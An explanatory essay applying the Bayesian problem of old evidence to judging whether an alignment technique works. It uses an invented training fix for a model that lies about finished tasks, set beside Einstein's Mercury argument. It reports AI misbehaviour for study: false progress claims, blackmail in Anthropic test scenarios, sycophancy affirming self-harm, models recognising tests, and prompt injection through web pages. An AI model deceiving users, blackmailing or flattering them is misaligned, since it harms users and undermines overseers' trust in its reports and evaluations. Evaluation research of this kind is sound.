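# The problem of old evidence in judging whether alignment techniques work

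## What it means to say that an alignment technique works

The problem of old evidence is a puzzle in the philosophy of science about whether facts that scientists already knew when someone proposed a hypothesis can still give anyone a reason to believe it. Work on AI safety faces a practical version of this puzzle. A developer sees an AI model misbehave, designs a remedy to fix it, and then finds that the model no longer misbehaves in the same situations. It is unclear how much this result should raise anyone's confidence that the remedy will work in untested situations.

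"Alignment" has several definitions, and they do not all agree. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety published in July 2026, gives a common one that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice researchers use a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In this sense, an alignment technique is a change to a model's training or set-up that is meant to make the model behave as intended. Often the change is extra training on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well, but it can be as small as an instruction placed at the start of every conversation.

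### From a failure to a test case

Developers usually design an alignment technique in response to a failure case, a situation in which someone has seen a model misbehave.

Some failure cases come from ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used AI models to search past conversations for drops in the user's mood and judge whether the assistant had caused them. Conversations with such a drop were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one of them, the assistant kept promising to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it could not do the work.

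Other failure cases come from behavioural audits, in which an auditor, often another AI model, improvises long scenarios and grades how the model behaves in them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes a leading auditing tool, Petri, which uses three models. The first invents a scenario and simulates everyone and everything in it, including the user and the output of software tools. The second is the model under test. The third reads the transcript and grades to what extent the behaviour of interest appeared.

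A recorded failure is easy to turn into a test by putting the next model in the same situation and seeing what happens. OpenAI does this on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's published safety evaluations are messages from real users that made an earlier model misbehave.

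Researchers then repair the model in a loop. They see a failure, design a fix, test the fixed model on that failure, and revise the fix to address what remains. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of this loop that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted after its models resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios in 2025. Anthropic's researchers guess at the root cause and run experiments to check the guess. They try candidate fixes, looking for one that also improves results on a test unlike the training data. They then use that fix in a large training run and watch for side effects.

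In an invented example, a developer tests a model as an office assistant. In each of 200 scenarios, a tool fails halfway through a task (a file will not open, a search returns nothing), and the user then asks whether the job is done. All 200 times the model says it is, though the record of its actions shows otherwise. The developer's researchers then train the model further on examples in which an assistant admits that a tool has failed, keeping the 200 scenarios out of the training examples. After the first version of this training, the model still deceives the user in 60 scenarios. The researchers read those 60 transcripts, write new kinds of examples and train again, which reduces the number to 12. After the third version, the number is zero. The researchers call this third version of the training M and report that it works.

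### Three claims that one pass can support

"M works" could mean any of the following:

1. M fixes these 200 cases.
2. M fixes this kind of failure: a model trained with M does not deceive its user in other situations either.
3. A model trained with M is trustworthy in use.

The claim about the 200 cases is close to a plain report of what happened. It still involves some inference, because a language model can answer the same message differently on each run and graders can make mistakes. But the researchers can run every scenario fifty times and check the grades by hand, which leaves little room for doubt.

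Generalizing from the 200 cases to the kind of failure is a different sort of step, since it covers situations that nobody has tested. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) gives an example of this step going wrong. Researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security holes, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then tried to repair the damage with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the researchers put an instruction about coding in front of the same questions, so that they resembled the original bad training data, the rate of bad answers was ten times as high. That higher rate was only 0.41%, so the repair had clearly had some effect, but it had not worked as well as the standard questions suggested.

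Trusting the model in real use requires much more evidence still. A model that is candid about failed tools may still obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and the 200 scenarios don't test for that. The extra training may also have made the model worse in other ways, and real use brings situations that the test-writers did not imagine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. *Singapore Consensus 2026* adds that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm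 unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm, in some users.

OpenAI has since measured part of this gap for tests built from known failures. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which some form of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about what guessing would achieve. Another method was right in 12. It takes a representative sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the Challenging Prompts cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material, and not deception. Still, prompts that made an old model misbehave seem to be a poor guide to how often a new one will.

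The problem is worse when misbehaviour is rare. One misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks appeared in 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. A random sample of 200 replies from real use would have about a 93% chance of containing no instance of it. So even 200 perfectly representative scenarios could not support a strong claim about use, and M's 200 scenarios are far from representative, since the developer kept them because the model had failed in them. Anthropic is careful about this with its own models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests and others like them, and Kutasov and colleagues call that result "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

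### Broad and narrow fixes

Whether M fixes the kind of failure depends on what the training changed inside the model. Suppose the model used to hide the truth whenever it would disappoint its user, and M removed this tendency. M is then a broad fix, because it removes the cause of a kind of failure. Suppose instead that the model learned something much more specific, roughly to confess when a tool has failed and the user asks about progress. M is then a narrow fix, which removes the failure only in cases like those used to design M. If a user asks this second model whether it has read the whole of a long contract, and no tool has failed, it may deceive the user as readily as before.

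On the 200 scenarios the two models behave identically. That is the root of the difficulty.

Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the failing cases when the problem is narrow, such as a single known trick for getting round a model's refusals. They thought the blackmail was a sign of a wider problem, and expected that training on near-copies of the test would "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The developer of M also has to judge whether deception is a narrow problem or a sign of a wider one, and cannot tell from the 200 scenarios alone.

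### Degrees of belief and the likelihood ratio

Nobody can tell whether M is broad or narrow just by looking into the model, so we have to ask how confident to be in each possibility. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with such questions, represents a person's confidence in a statement as a number between 0 and 1 and requires these numbers to obey the laws of probability. When new evidence comes in, the person drops every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

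Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive medical test, it is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

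The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American death rates. J. Doe is a person picked at random from the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during that year, so the probability that Doe did is 0.0087, or odds of about 1 to 114. We then learn that Doe was at least 75 years old. This was true of 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived the year, so the likelihood ratio is 57 divided by 5.6, or about 10. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to about 1 to 11, a probability of 0.082.

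Doe still probably survived. A likelihood ratio of 10 is respectable evidence, but here it raised a low probability of death to one that is still low. The ratio also depends on how common old age was among the survivors, not just among the dead. If 57% of the survivors had also been over 75, the ratio would have been 1, and Doe's age would have been no evidence of death.

The same rule works for two rival hypotheses, even if neither is simply the denial of the other. The likelihood ratio is then the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For M, the ratio depends heavily on the choice of rival. If the hypothesis that M is a broad fix is compared with the hypothesis that M does nothing, the ratio is enormous, because a model that deceived its user 200 times out of 200 would be very unlikely to stop by chance. If the rival is instead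 that M is a narrow fix, the clean result is probable under both hypotheses. How far this second ratio exceeds 1 depends on how the researchers arrived at M, and estimating it requires further assumptions.

### Development set and held-out test

Machine learning researchers have long kept the cases used to develop a system separate from the cases used to test it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces this method to splitting the data in two, letting people do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the other. In practice there is usually a third part, the development set, which contains the test cases whose results the designers used to improve their technique. A held-out test is one whose cases and results played no part in designing or choosing the technique.

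M's 200 scenarios are a development set, even though the model never trained on them, because the researchers used them to develop M. They read the 60 transcripts in which the first version failed and wrote new training examples in response, and they chose the third version because it had no failures.

A test's role can also change as people use it. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) objects that researchers in language processing were comparing more and more models on the test data, which makes the test less reliable. The paper proposes a separate "tune-set" for model picking, so that researchers can safely compare versions of a new model on the development data and leave the test data alone. An alignment study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, keeps these roles separate. For each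 kind of failure, the AI agents designing the methods may improve their scores as much as they can on three to five sets of test questions, while a further set stays hidden from them. The human researchers used the hidden set to pick one of the leading methods for more testing, so they stopped counting that set as the final test of the chosen method. For the final test they used a Petri audit, whose results had not influenced the choice.

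The developer of M has no such audit, only the results on the 200 scenarios, and could misjudge them in two opposite ways. One is to give the passes no weight because the researchers knew about every failure and kept revising until none remained, so the clean result surprised nobody. Someone who reasons this way should be exactly as confident in M as in a technique that nobody has ever run, or in the first version, which left 60 failures. The other mistake is to treat the 200 passes as if they were on new scenarios that the researchers had never seen. Someone who reasons this way would learn nothing more from a held-out test, and could release the model based on results that a narrow fix would have produced just as well.

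## The Bayesian problem of old evidence, and what is old in a safety test

There is a respectable argument for giving M no credit for its 200 passes. In Bayesian epistemology, a fact that people were already certain of cannot change their degrees of belief, and this seems to hold even when a new theory explains that fact for the first time.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, turned this into an objection to the Bayesian account of evidence, because scientists often argue from long-known facts. Copernicus relied on observations astronomers had made over millennia. Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established. Later writers most often took up his example of Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit.

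### Mercury and general relativity

Mercury moves round the Sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, creeps forward over the centuries. In Newtonian theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers observed 45 seconds more than the theory predicted, give or take 5 (Janssen and Renn, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, 2021). In November 1915 Einstein showed that his new general theory of relativity added 43 seconds, which closed the gap.

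The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had computed the anomaly more than half a century earlier, so it was already known. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, reports that practically all physicists, then and now, have nevertheless regarded Mercury's anomaly as the most powerful of the three early tests of the theory. The other two were the reddening of light by gravity and the bending of starlight by the Sun, which astronomers did not measure until 1919.

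### The derivation

Let H be the hypothesis that general relativity is true, and let E be the fact that Mercury's perihelion advances by the observed amount. Bayes' theorem, written with probabilities instead of odds, is:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

On the usual Bayesian definition, E confirms H if P(H given E) is greater than P(H). Glymour's argument then takes three steps.

1. Scientists already knew E in 1915, so P(E) = 1.
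2. If P(E) = 1, there is no probability left for any possibility in which E is false, and this includes the possibilities in which H is true. So P(E given H) = 1.
3. Putting both values into the theorem gives P(H given E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).

So E does not confirm H. The same steps work for any theory whose initial probability was above zero, even one that has no connection with Mercury.

An obvious reply, and a historically fair one, is that nobody was completely certain of E. Le Verrier, and later the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, had approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that the series converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. Eric Doolittle finally got almost the same value as Newcomb by a different method in 1912. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, calls this kind of reply the most effective one possible,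 since it would remove the problem altogether.

Suppose P(H) is 0.20 and E follows from H, so that P(E given H) is 1. The table shows how much learning E raises the probability of H, depending on how probable E was beforehand.

| P(E) beforehand | P(H given E), starting from P(H) = 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 0.99 | 0.202 |
| 0.90 | 0.222 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 |

If P(E) is 0.99, the theory gains only a fifth of a percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's heart palpitations. In general, because P(E given H) can't exceed 1, learning E can't multiply the probability of H by more than 1 / P(E). Glymour makes the same point when he calls his result "fairly stable".

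Some writers deny that there is a problem. Wagenmakers, in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, points out that we can ask how probable four sixes in seven throws would be if the die were fair, even when we already know the result. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, call the claim that Bayesian analysis gives no weight to old evidence "simply incorrect". But such replies replace the probability a person actually gives to E with another number, and philosophers disagree about how to choose it.

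### How Mercury helped then, and why it still counts

Glymour's derivation raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how Einstein's confidence in general relativity could rise in November 1915, when he had known about Mercury's anomalous orbit for years. The second is why that orbit is still a good reason to accept the theory today, when physicists have long been sure of both. Garber calls these the historical and ahistorical problems in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, and Sprenger (2015) calls them dynamic and static in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*.

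The static question comes up even for evidence that was new when it arrived. By 1920 physicists also already knew the starlight measurement, so it could no longer raise their confidence. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, calls this version "old new evidence" and thinks it fairly easy to deal with. In his view, confirming a theory is an event that happens when someone learns the evidence and becomes more confident. From then on, the fact is evidence for the theory because that event took place. The starlight measurement confirmed the theory in 1919 and has been evidence for it ever since.

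This makes the value of a result depend on what people believed when they learned it. In an example from Eells, a theory has a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.7 given evidence E alone, 0.9 given evidence F alone and 0.8 given both. Learning E first raises someone's confidence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning E after F lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8.

The dynamic question is harder. Eells separates theories designed to explain E from theories that were not. He and Garber both hold that E cannot confirm a theory designed to fit it, though this is disputed. Einstein's theory is hard to place in either group with respect to Mercury's motion. Howson writes that Einstein did not use Mercury's motion in constructing the theory, but Weinstein, in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein already hoped that his theory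 of gravitation would explain it.

In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso also calculated how Mercury's perihelion should move under a draft version of general relativity. They first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century, because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. The correct figure for the draft theory was 18, less than half of what they needed. Janssen and Renn describe how Einstein kept quiet about this result and went on working on the draft theory for two more years. In November 1915 he listed it among his reasons for giving that theory up.

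So Mercury had some influence on which theory Einstein kept, much as the 200 scenarios influenced which version of M the developer kept. But Einstein did not adjust the new equations to make them give 43. He told the mathematician David Hilbert that the result followed from the theory without any guiding hypotheses.

### What is old in a test of M

By the time the developer reports that M works, its researchers know four different things:

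1. The failure exists.
2. The test consists of these 200 scenarios.
3. The first version of the training left 60 failures.
4. The final version, after two rounds of revision, left none.

These facts became known at different times, and they bear on M in different ways. Not all of them are old evidence, even though the researchers knew from the start about the failure they were working on.

The existence of the failure is old in Glymour's full sense. It is also no evidence for M, because the original model would have deceived its users whether or not anyone later found a good remedy. But it may support the researchers' diagnosis. Suppose they think the model hides the truth whenever the truth would disappoint the user. This diagnosis relates to the 200 deceptions roughly as general relativity relates to Mercury's orbit, since it is meant to explain facts that everyone already knew. If the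 diagnosis is right, training based on it has a better chance of being a broad fix. The problem of old evidence therefore affects M indirectly, through the diagnosis.

Researchers who know which scenarios are in the test still don't know in advance whether the model will pass. But they can write training examples with those scenarios in mind, which makes a narrow fix more likely to pass. A pass on known scenarios is therefore weaker evidence for a broad fix than a pass on unseen ones would be.

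The first run of M gives new evidence on old cases. Glymour's coin example fits it better than Mercury does. If a coin lands heads twice in three flips, we judge whether it is fair using the probability that this result had before the flips. He thinks Mercury is harder because belief in the anomaly grew over decades, possibly with setbacks, so no single earlier probability is the obvious choice. For M, we can use the probability from after training had finished but before anyone had looked at the scores.

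A technique can still score poorly on cases that researchers already know. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes 400 test cases that researchers had already used to assess the risks of several AI models. They gave one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, extra training aimed at the weaknesses they had diagnosed, then ran it on the same 400 cases again. The average failure rate fell only from 0.32 to 0.25, so more than three quarters of the failures remained. A variant of the training that targeted a single factor lowered the rate only to 0.28.

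### The pass after revision

The clean score of M's final version is different, because the researchers meant to keep revising until they got one. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the result of the last toss is no evidence about whether the coin is fair, because it would have been heads either way. The number of tosses would be some evidence.

The limit from Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for M. Suppose that, before the project starts, an observer thinks it 95% likely that the researchers will end up with a clean score, and 30% likely that their final version, whichever it is, will be a broad fix. When the clean score arrives, that 30% can rise to at most 0.30 / 0.95, or about 32%. The increase is so small because the clean score was nearly certain before the project began. The same arithmetic applies in Glymour's problem, where E was certain by the time the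 theory appeared.

The researchers learned something about the third version when it passed, because they had just seen the second version fail 12 times and could not be sure about the next one. But an outsider who hears only that the developer finished with a clean score learns very little, because some version was almost bound to get there. The full sequence of 60, 12 and 0 failures is more informative, because if the researchers had needed thirty versions, we would have more reason to suspect that they had patched the scenarios a few at a time.

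Mortera and Thompson illustrate the difference with an example from criminal law. A man on trial for murder says that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. DNA from the scene has a profile that is much more common among Samoans than in most other groups. They assume that a guilty defendant who had not seen the DNA report would have a 5% chance of inventing a Samoan killer, while one who had seen it would be certain to. A truthful witness to a killing by a Samoan would say so in either case. The defendant's statement therefore favours his story over his guilt by 20 to 1 if he had not seen the report, but favours neither if he had. M's researchers were in the position of a defendant who had seen the report, because they read the transcripts of the 60 failures before writing their next examples.

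*Knowing* the cases matters to the extent that it makes even a bad fix likely to pass. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) argues similarly about Mercury that the issue is how well tested a hypothesis is, not whether the results are new. Some known cases are also harder than others for a narrow fix to pass. For this reason, Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents revised their methods against known scores, chose test sets that differ in source and framing. Their tests of whether a model can be tricked into helping with harmful requests disguise the requests in three ways, with a string of added text, a role-play persona or a change of wording. A method that works against only one disguise would do badly on the other two. M's 200 scenarios all have the same plot, so a narrow fix could pass them much more easily.

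### Where the comparison with Mercury breaks down

Revising a scientific theory does not change the world it describes. Mercury moved the same way in 1913, when Einstein's equations gave 18 seconds, as in 1915, when they gave 43. M, by contrast, changes the model that the developer is testing. The original model deceived its users in the 200 scenarios and the retrained model does not, but these are facts about two different models. The second fact could not have been old evidence before the training, because the retrained model did not exist yet.

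This difference helps M's case because test results can provide new information, but it also makes those results less impressive. Einstein could not change Mercury's orbit to fit his theory, whereas M's researchers can adjust the model until it behaves well in exactly the situations they will check.

Einstein could have changed his equations to suit Mercury, but that would have had consequences elsewhere, because the equations applied to everything that moves under gravity, including light. Weinstein notes that the draft theory implied that the Sun bends starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, while the 1915 theory gave about 1.7. The equations that got Mercury right therefore also gave a new prediction about starlight, which astronomers could check. Extra training is not guaranteed to have consequences elsewhere, and M may have no effect on anything except failed tools.

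Someone can also build a theory that fits the known facts but predicts nothing else. Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, imagines a rival of Einstein's called Dr. Bad, whose "theory of gravity" is simply a list of every observation of the orbits of planets and other bodies. It fits Mercury's orbit at least as well as general relativity does. A narrow fix is the engineering equivalent of Dr. Bad's list, except that nobody can tell it is a list by reading the model.

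### Too little credit and too much

The strict reading of Glymour's argument gives M too little credit because it treats old cases as old results. The researchers knew about the failure and had chosen the scenarios, so a strict reader assigns a probability of 1 to everything in their report and learns nothing from it. By the same reasoning, the Qwen researchers should have had no preference between training that reached 0.25 and training that reached 0.28.

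The 200 clean results rule out the possibility that M did nothing, but a careless reader takes them as proof of a broad fix. Dr. Bad gets credit through the same mistake. His list fits the observations that Newton's theory could not explain, so those observations count against Newton, but they give no reason to prefer Einstein to Dr. Bad.

Suppose the first version of the training had passed all 200 scenarios. Before the run, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the training has no useful effect, a 35% chance that it is a narrow fix and a 15% chance that it is a broad one, and assumes that either kind of fix would pass. The result rules out the first possibility and raises the others in proportion, to 70% for a narrow fix and 30% for a broad one. The chance of a broad fix has doubled, but a narrow fix is still more than twice as likely. A strict reader would mistakenly have left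 the chance of a broad fix at 15%, and a careless one would mistakenly have put it close to 100%.

In the example as it actually happened, the first version's 140 passes had already shown that the training did something, so the final clean score added less evidence.

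## Proposed solutions and the credit each gives to a known failure

Anyone who has read the developer's report already knows that M passed all 200 scenarios. If Glymour's argument is right, those passes can no longer support any claim about M. Most philosophers who have tried to avoid this conclusion keep Bayes' theorem but change how it is applied, such as whose degrees of belief go into it or what they say the scientist has learned. As before, H is a hypothesis and E is a fact that people already know. Here, H is that M is a broad fix, and E is its clean score.

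### Leaving the evidence out

Howson (1991), in *The 'old evidence' problem*, defended the simplest answer, which is to judge E by the difference it would make to someone who did not know it yet. We remove E from a person's background knowledge and ask whether learning E would then raise the probability of H.

This works well for coins, as Glymour accepts. Suppose a coin has landed heads 8 times in 10. The probability of that result is about 4% if the coin is fair and about 30% if it lands heads 80% of the time. The result therefore favours bias over fairness by about 7 to 1, however long ago the tosses took place.

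Mercury is harder because E is connected to so much else that astronomers know. Some of the connections are logical, as the philosopher Charles Chihara pointed out. A person who is certain of E is also certain of "E or pigs can fly". If we delete only E, she can infer it again from that belief and her knowledge that pigs can't fly. Other connections are historical. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, notes that astronomers ran further investigations because of the anomaly, so we would have to remove those results too. Going back to 1859, when Le Verrier recognised the anomaly, would give us beliefs quite unlike Einstein's in 1915. It also seems practically impossible to construct a history in which nobody noticed the anomaly. Van Fraassen doubts that anyone can say whether the scientists in such a history would have been ready for Einstein's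 theory. Eells added that some theories would never have existed if nobody had known the evidence.

That last objection applies fully to M. If the developer had not known that its model deceived users when tools failed, nobody would have made M, so there is no fact about how confident the researchers would have been in it.

An assessor of M can start from what was known just before anyone saw the final score, so she has to remove only that score from her evidence. She then asks how probable a clean score was if M is a broad fix, and how probable it was if M is a narrow one.

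An observer who subtracts old evidence from what she knows must be careful not to remove too much. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* warns that if statisticians subtract the data, it no longer matters how they used those data to arrive at their hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that a broad fix would have a 95% chance of passing all 200 scenarios. A narrow fix would have a 90% chance if the researchers had revised it against those scenarios, but only a 10% chance if they had never seen them. The observer starts with a 30% chance that the fix is broad and a 70% chance that it is narrow. If she remembers that the researchers revised it against the scenarios, the likelihood ratio is 95 to 90, and the chance that it is broad rises to about 31%. If she removes that fact too and treats the scenarios as unseen, the ratio is 95 to 10, and the chance rises to about 80%.

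Howson argued in 1991 that objections like Chihara's are easy to answer, but by 2017 he had given up the solution for a different reason. Subjective Bayesianism takes probabilities to be a person's actual degrees of belief, so someone who is certain of E breaks the theory's rules if she reasons as if she were not. He turned instead to objective Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how plausible one statement makes another, whatever anyone happens to know. General relativity makes the observed motion of Mercury practically certain, while Newtonian theory makes it extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio is therefore so large that general relativity is strongly confirmed unless its initial probability was negligible, and Howson sees no need to put a number on that probability.

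M's assessor has to be more careful about the prior probability of a broad fix. Her likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so her conclusion depends almost entirely on that prior.

### Discovering that the theory explains the evidence

Leaving E out does not obviously help with the dynamic question of how Einstein's confidence could rise in November 1915. He learned that month that his theory gave the right figure. In 1983 Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each built a solution on this idea. Let X be the statement that H entails E. Even if E is certain, learning X can raise the probability of H.

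The rules of probability create an obstacle by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. If H entails E, then X is a logical truth, and an ideal Bayesian has known it all along. Garber replied that we should think of Bayesian theory as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, not a robot that does all of science. The calculator treats X as a single statement with no inner structure and follows a special rule that anyone certain of both H and X must be certain of E. In his example, E is certain and the other probabilities are as follows.

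| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

H starts with a probability of 0.4. Learning X leaves only the "X is true" column, so the probability of H becomes 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

But other numbers obey the same rule. If we put 0.1 in the top left cell and 0.3 in each of the others, H again starts at 0.4, and learning X lowers it to 0.25. So the example proves that learning X can confirm H, but gives no guidance about when it does. Jeffrey tried to fill this gap with five premises, where Y is the statement that H entails that E is false:

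1. E is certain.
2. H, X and Y all have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.
3. X and Y are not both true.
4. Learning "X or Y", without learning which, would not lower the probability of H.
5. If H and Y are both true, E is false.

Since E is certain, the fifth premise means that H must be false wherever Y is true. Suppose someone learns "X or Y". By the fourth premise, H is at least as probable as before, even though Y is true and H false in some of the remaining possibilities. If she then learns that X is the true one, she can rule out those possibilities, so the probability of H must rise.

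The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is hard to defend. Jeffrey's example was Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation would have implications for the tides before he knew what they were, and counted this in the theory's favour. Sprenger answers that this was a good reason to work on the theory but no reason to think it true, since a theory that makes definite claims about the tides has more ways of being wrong. John Earman, another philosopher of science, found that if X and Y are equally probable, the premise implies that learning X at least doubles the probability of H. The premise therefore cannot hold for any theory that people already think more likely than not. Earman's own replacements are not much easier to defend. One comes close to assuming what he wanted to prove. The other requires scientists to be certain from the start that the theory settles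 whether E is true, but Einstein was still uncertain of this in his paper on Mercury, where he noted that he had no proof that his solution was the only one.

van Fraassen attacked X itself. Garber's special rule is too weak to make X mean "H entails E", because the plain statement "H and E" obeys the rule as well. A real statement of entailment should also obey what logicians call conditional proof: roughly, if supposing H always brings E with it, then H entails E. But for somebody who is already certain of E, supposing anything at all brings E with it. With this second rule in place, X becomes certain as soon as E does, and Einstein would have had nothing left to learn.

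Earman also doubted that the solution describes what scientists do. Einstein wrote of Mercury's orbit as his evidence, and nothing suggests that he thought of the entailment as evidence. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher 2021) takes up a related point of Earman's about physics students. They usually hear that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn any details of the theory, so for them X is old evidence too.

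#### Two repairs

In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced entailment with explanation. In their version, a scientist learns that H adequately explains E, and also considers whether H's best competitor does too. They assumed that H is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does or neither does. They also assumed that H is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does, and at least as probable as if neither does. These assumptions imply that learning that H explains E raises the probability of H.

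*On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2020) points out that these seemingly harmless assumptions allow H to become *less* probable when someone learns that H explains E and its competitor does not, which is surely the most favorable result for H. Eva and Hartmann rule this out by assuming that H is equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does. Howson objects on more basic grounds. He argues that whether H explains E should follow from the content of H and the background information, so Hartmann and Fitelson are still giving a probability below 1 to what is really a logical truth.

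Sprenger's repair, also from 2015, combines this approach with leaving E out. He imagines a scientist who understands the theoretical principles well but does not know the whole record of observations and makes mistakes in logic. For this scientist, if H is false, learning that H would have predicted E does not change the probability of E. Similarly, if Steven's skiing holiday is off because his employer refused him leave, learning that he would have bought a winter jacket for it should not change our minds about whether he will buy one anyway. From this and two further conditions, Sprenger proves that learning that H accounts for E raises the probability of H given E.

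Eva and Hartmann reject one of those conditions, which in some cases requires that E not be too probable if H is true but does not account for E. For example, someone sitting at a desk can be almost certain that it is sunny outside without thinking that the desk explains the weather. Pregel objects instead that Einstein already knew E when he made his discovery, so a proof about someone who does not know E is "an elegant solution to the wrong problem". Sprenger could reply that the imagined scientist might be nearly certain of E, which would bring her close to Einstein's position. But Pregel calculates that if 1% of doubt about E remains, the discovery can raise the probability of H by at most about one percentage point, which is far too little to explain how strongly Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory.

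#### Finding out why M works

For M, the counterpart of Einstein's discovery is finding out why the training removed the failure. The researchers know that M passes but may not know what changed inside it, and they have to run experiments to find out because they can't deduce the answer by logic alone. This removes the worst technical problem, since their findings are new evidence that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle without Garber's allowance for learning logical facts.

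But some explanations are too easy to obtain to count as support. Sprenger gives a formal reason for Garber's view that E cannot confirm a theory H designed to fit it: the designer was certain from the start that H would explain E, so learning that it does cannot raise their confidence in H. In Sprenger's account, a more surprising explanation gives H more support.

If the researchers concluded from the transcripts that the model hides disappointing truths, they should not be impressed that this diagnosis fits the transcripts. But suppose they later remember an old complaint from a user, whom the model had falsely told that it had read all of a long contract. The diagnosis explains this complaint, even though they had not been thinking of it and it has nothing to do with failed tools. That would be much more like Einstein's case, and it should make them more confident in the diagnosis. Whether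 M fixed the problem they diagnosed would still be a separate question.

### Ruling out the other explanations

An explanation is worth less when a rival explains the same facts equally well. Eva and Hartmann built their own solution on this point. Let A be the statement that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. They need just one premise, which is that H is more probable if A is true than if A is false. Scientists then become more confident in H whenever they become more confident in A, even if they never become certain of it:

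new P(H) = P(H given A) × new P(A) + P(H given not-A) × new P(not-A)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. If a scientist's confidence in A rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while she remains certain of E, her confidence in H rises from 0.24 to 0.52.

Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused Mercury's anomaly, and the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger suggested a ring of matter around the Sun. Eva and Hartmann argue that neither explanation was a serious competitor to general relativity by 1915, and that general relativity would have gained far less support, perhaps almost none, if one had been. They also imagine a proof that every theory in some large and varied group explains E. Such a proof would give little support to any one theory in the group, because it would not set that theory apart from the rest.

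M is in a worse position than general relativity was, because its clean score has several serious explanations besides a broad fix:

- The model has memorised the cases. The training examples may have resembled the 200 scenarios so closely that it learned to respond to particular names or phrases. Researchers can change these and run the scenarios again.
- The model now always denies having finished. It would then pass every scenario in which a tool fails, much as a model that refuses every request would pass any test for harmful answers. Researchers can check this by running the same scenarios with tools that work.
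- The model has learned to confess only when a tool has failed, which is the narrow fix. To check this, researchers need situations in which it has some other reason to deceive.

The graders may also have been too lenient, or the model may have recognised that it was in a test.

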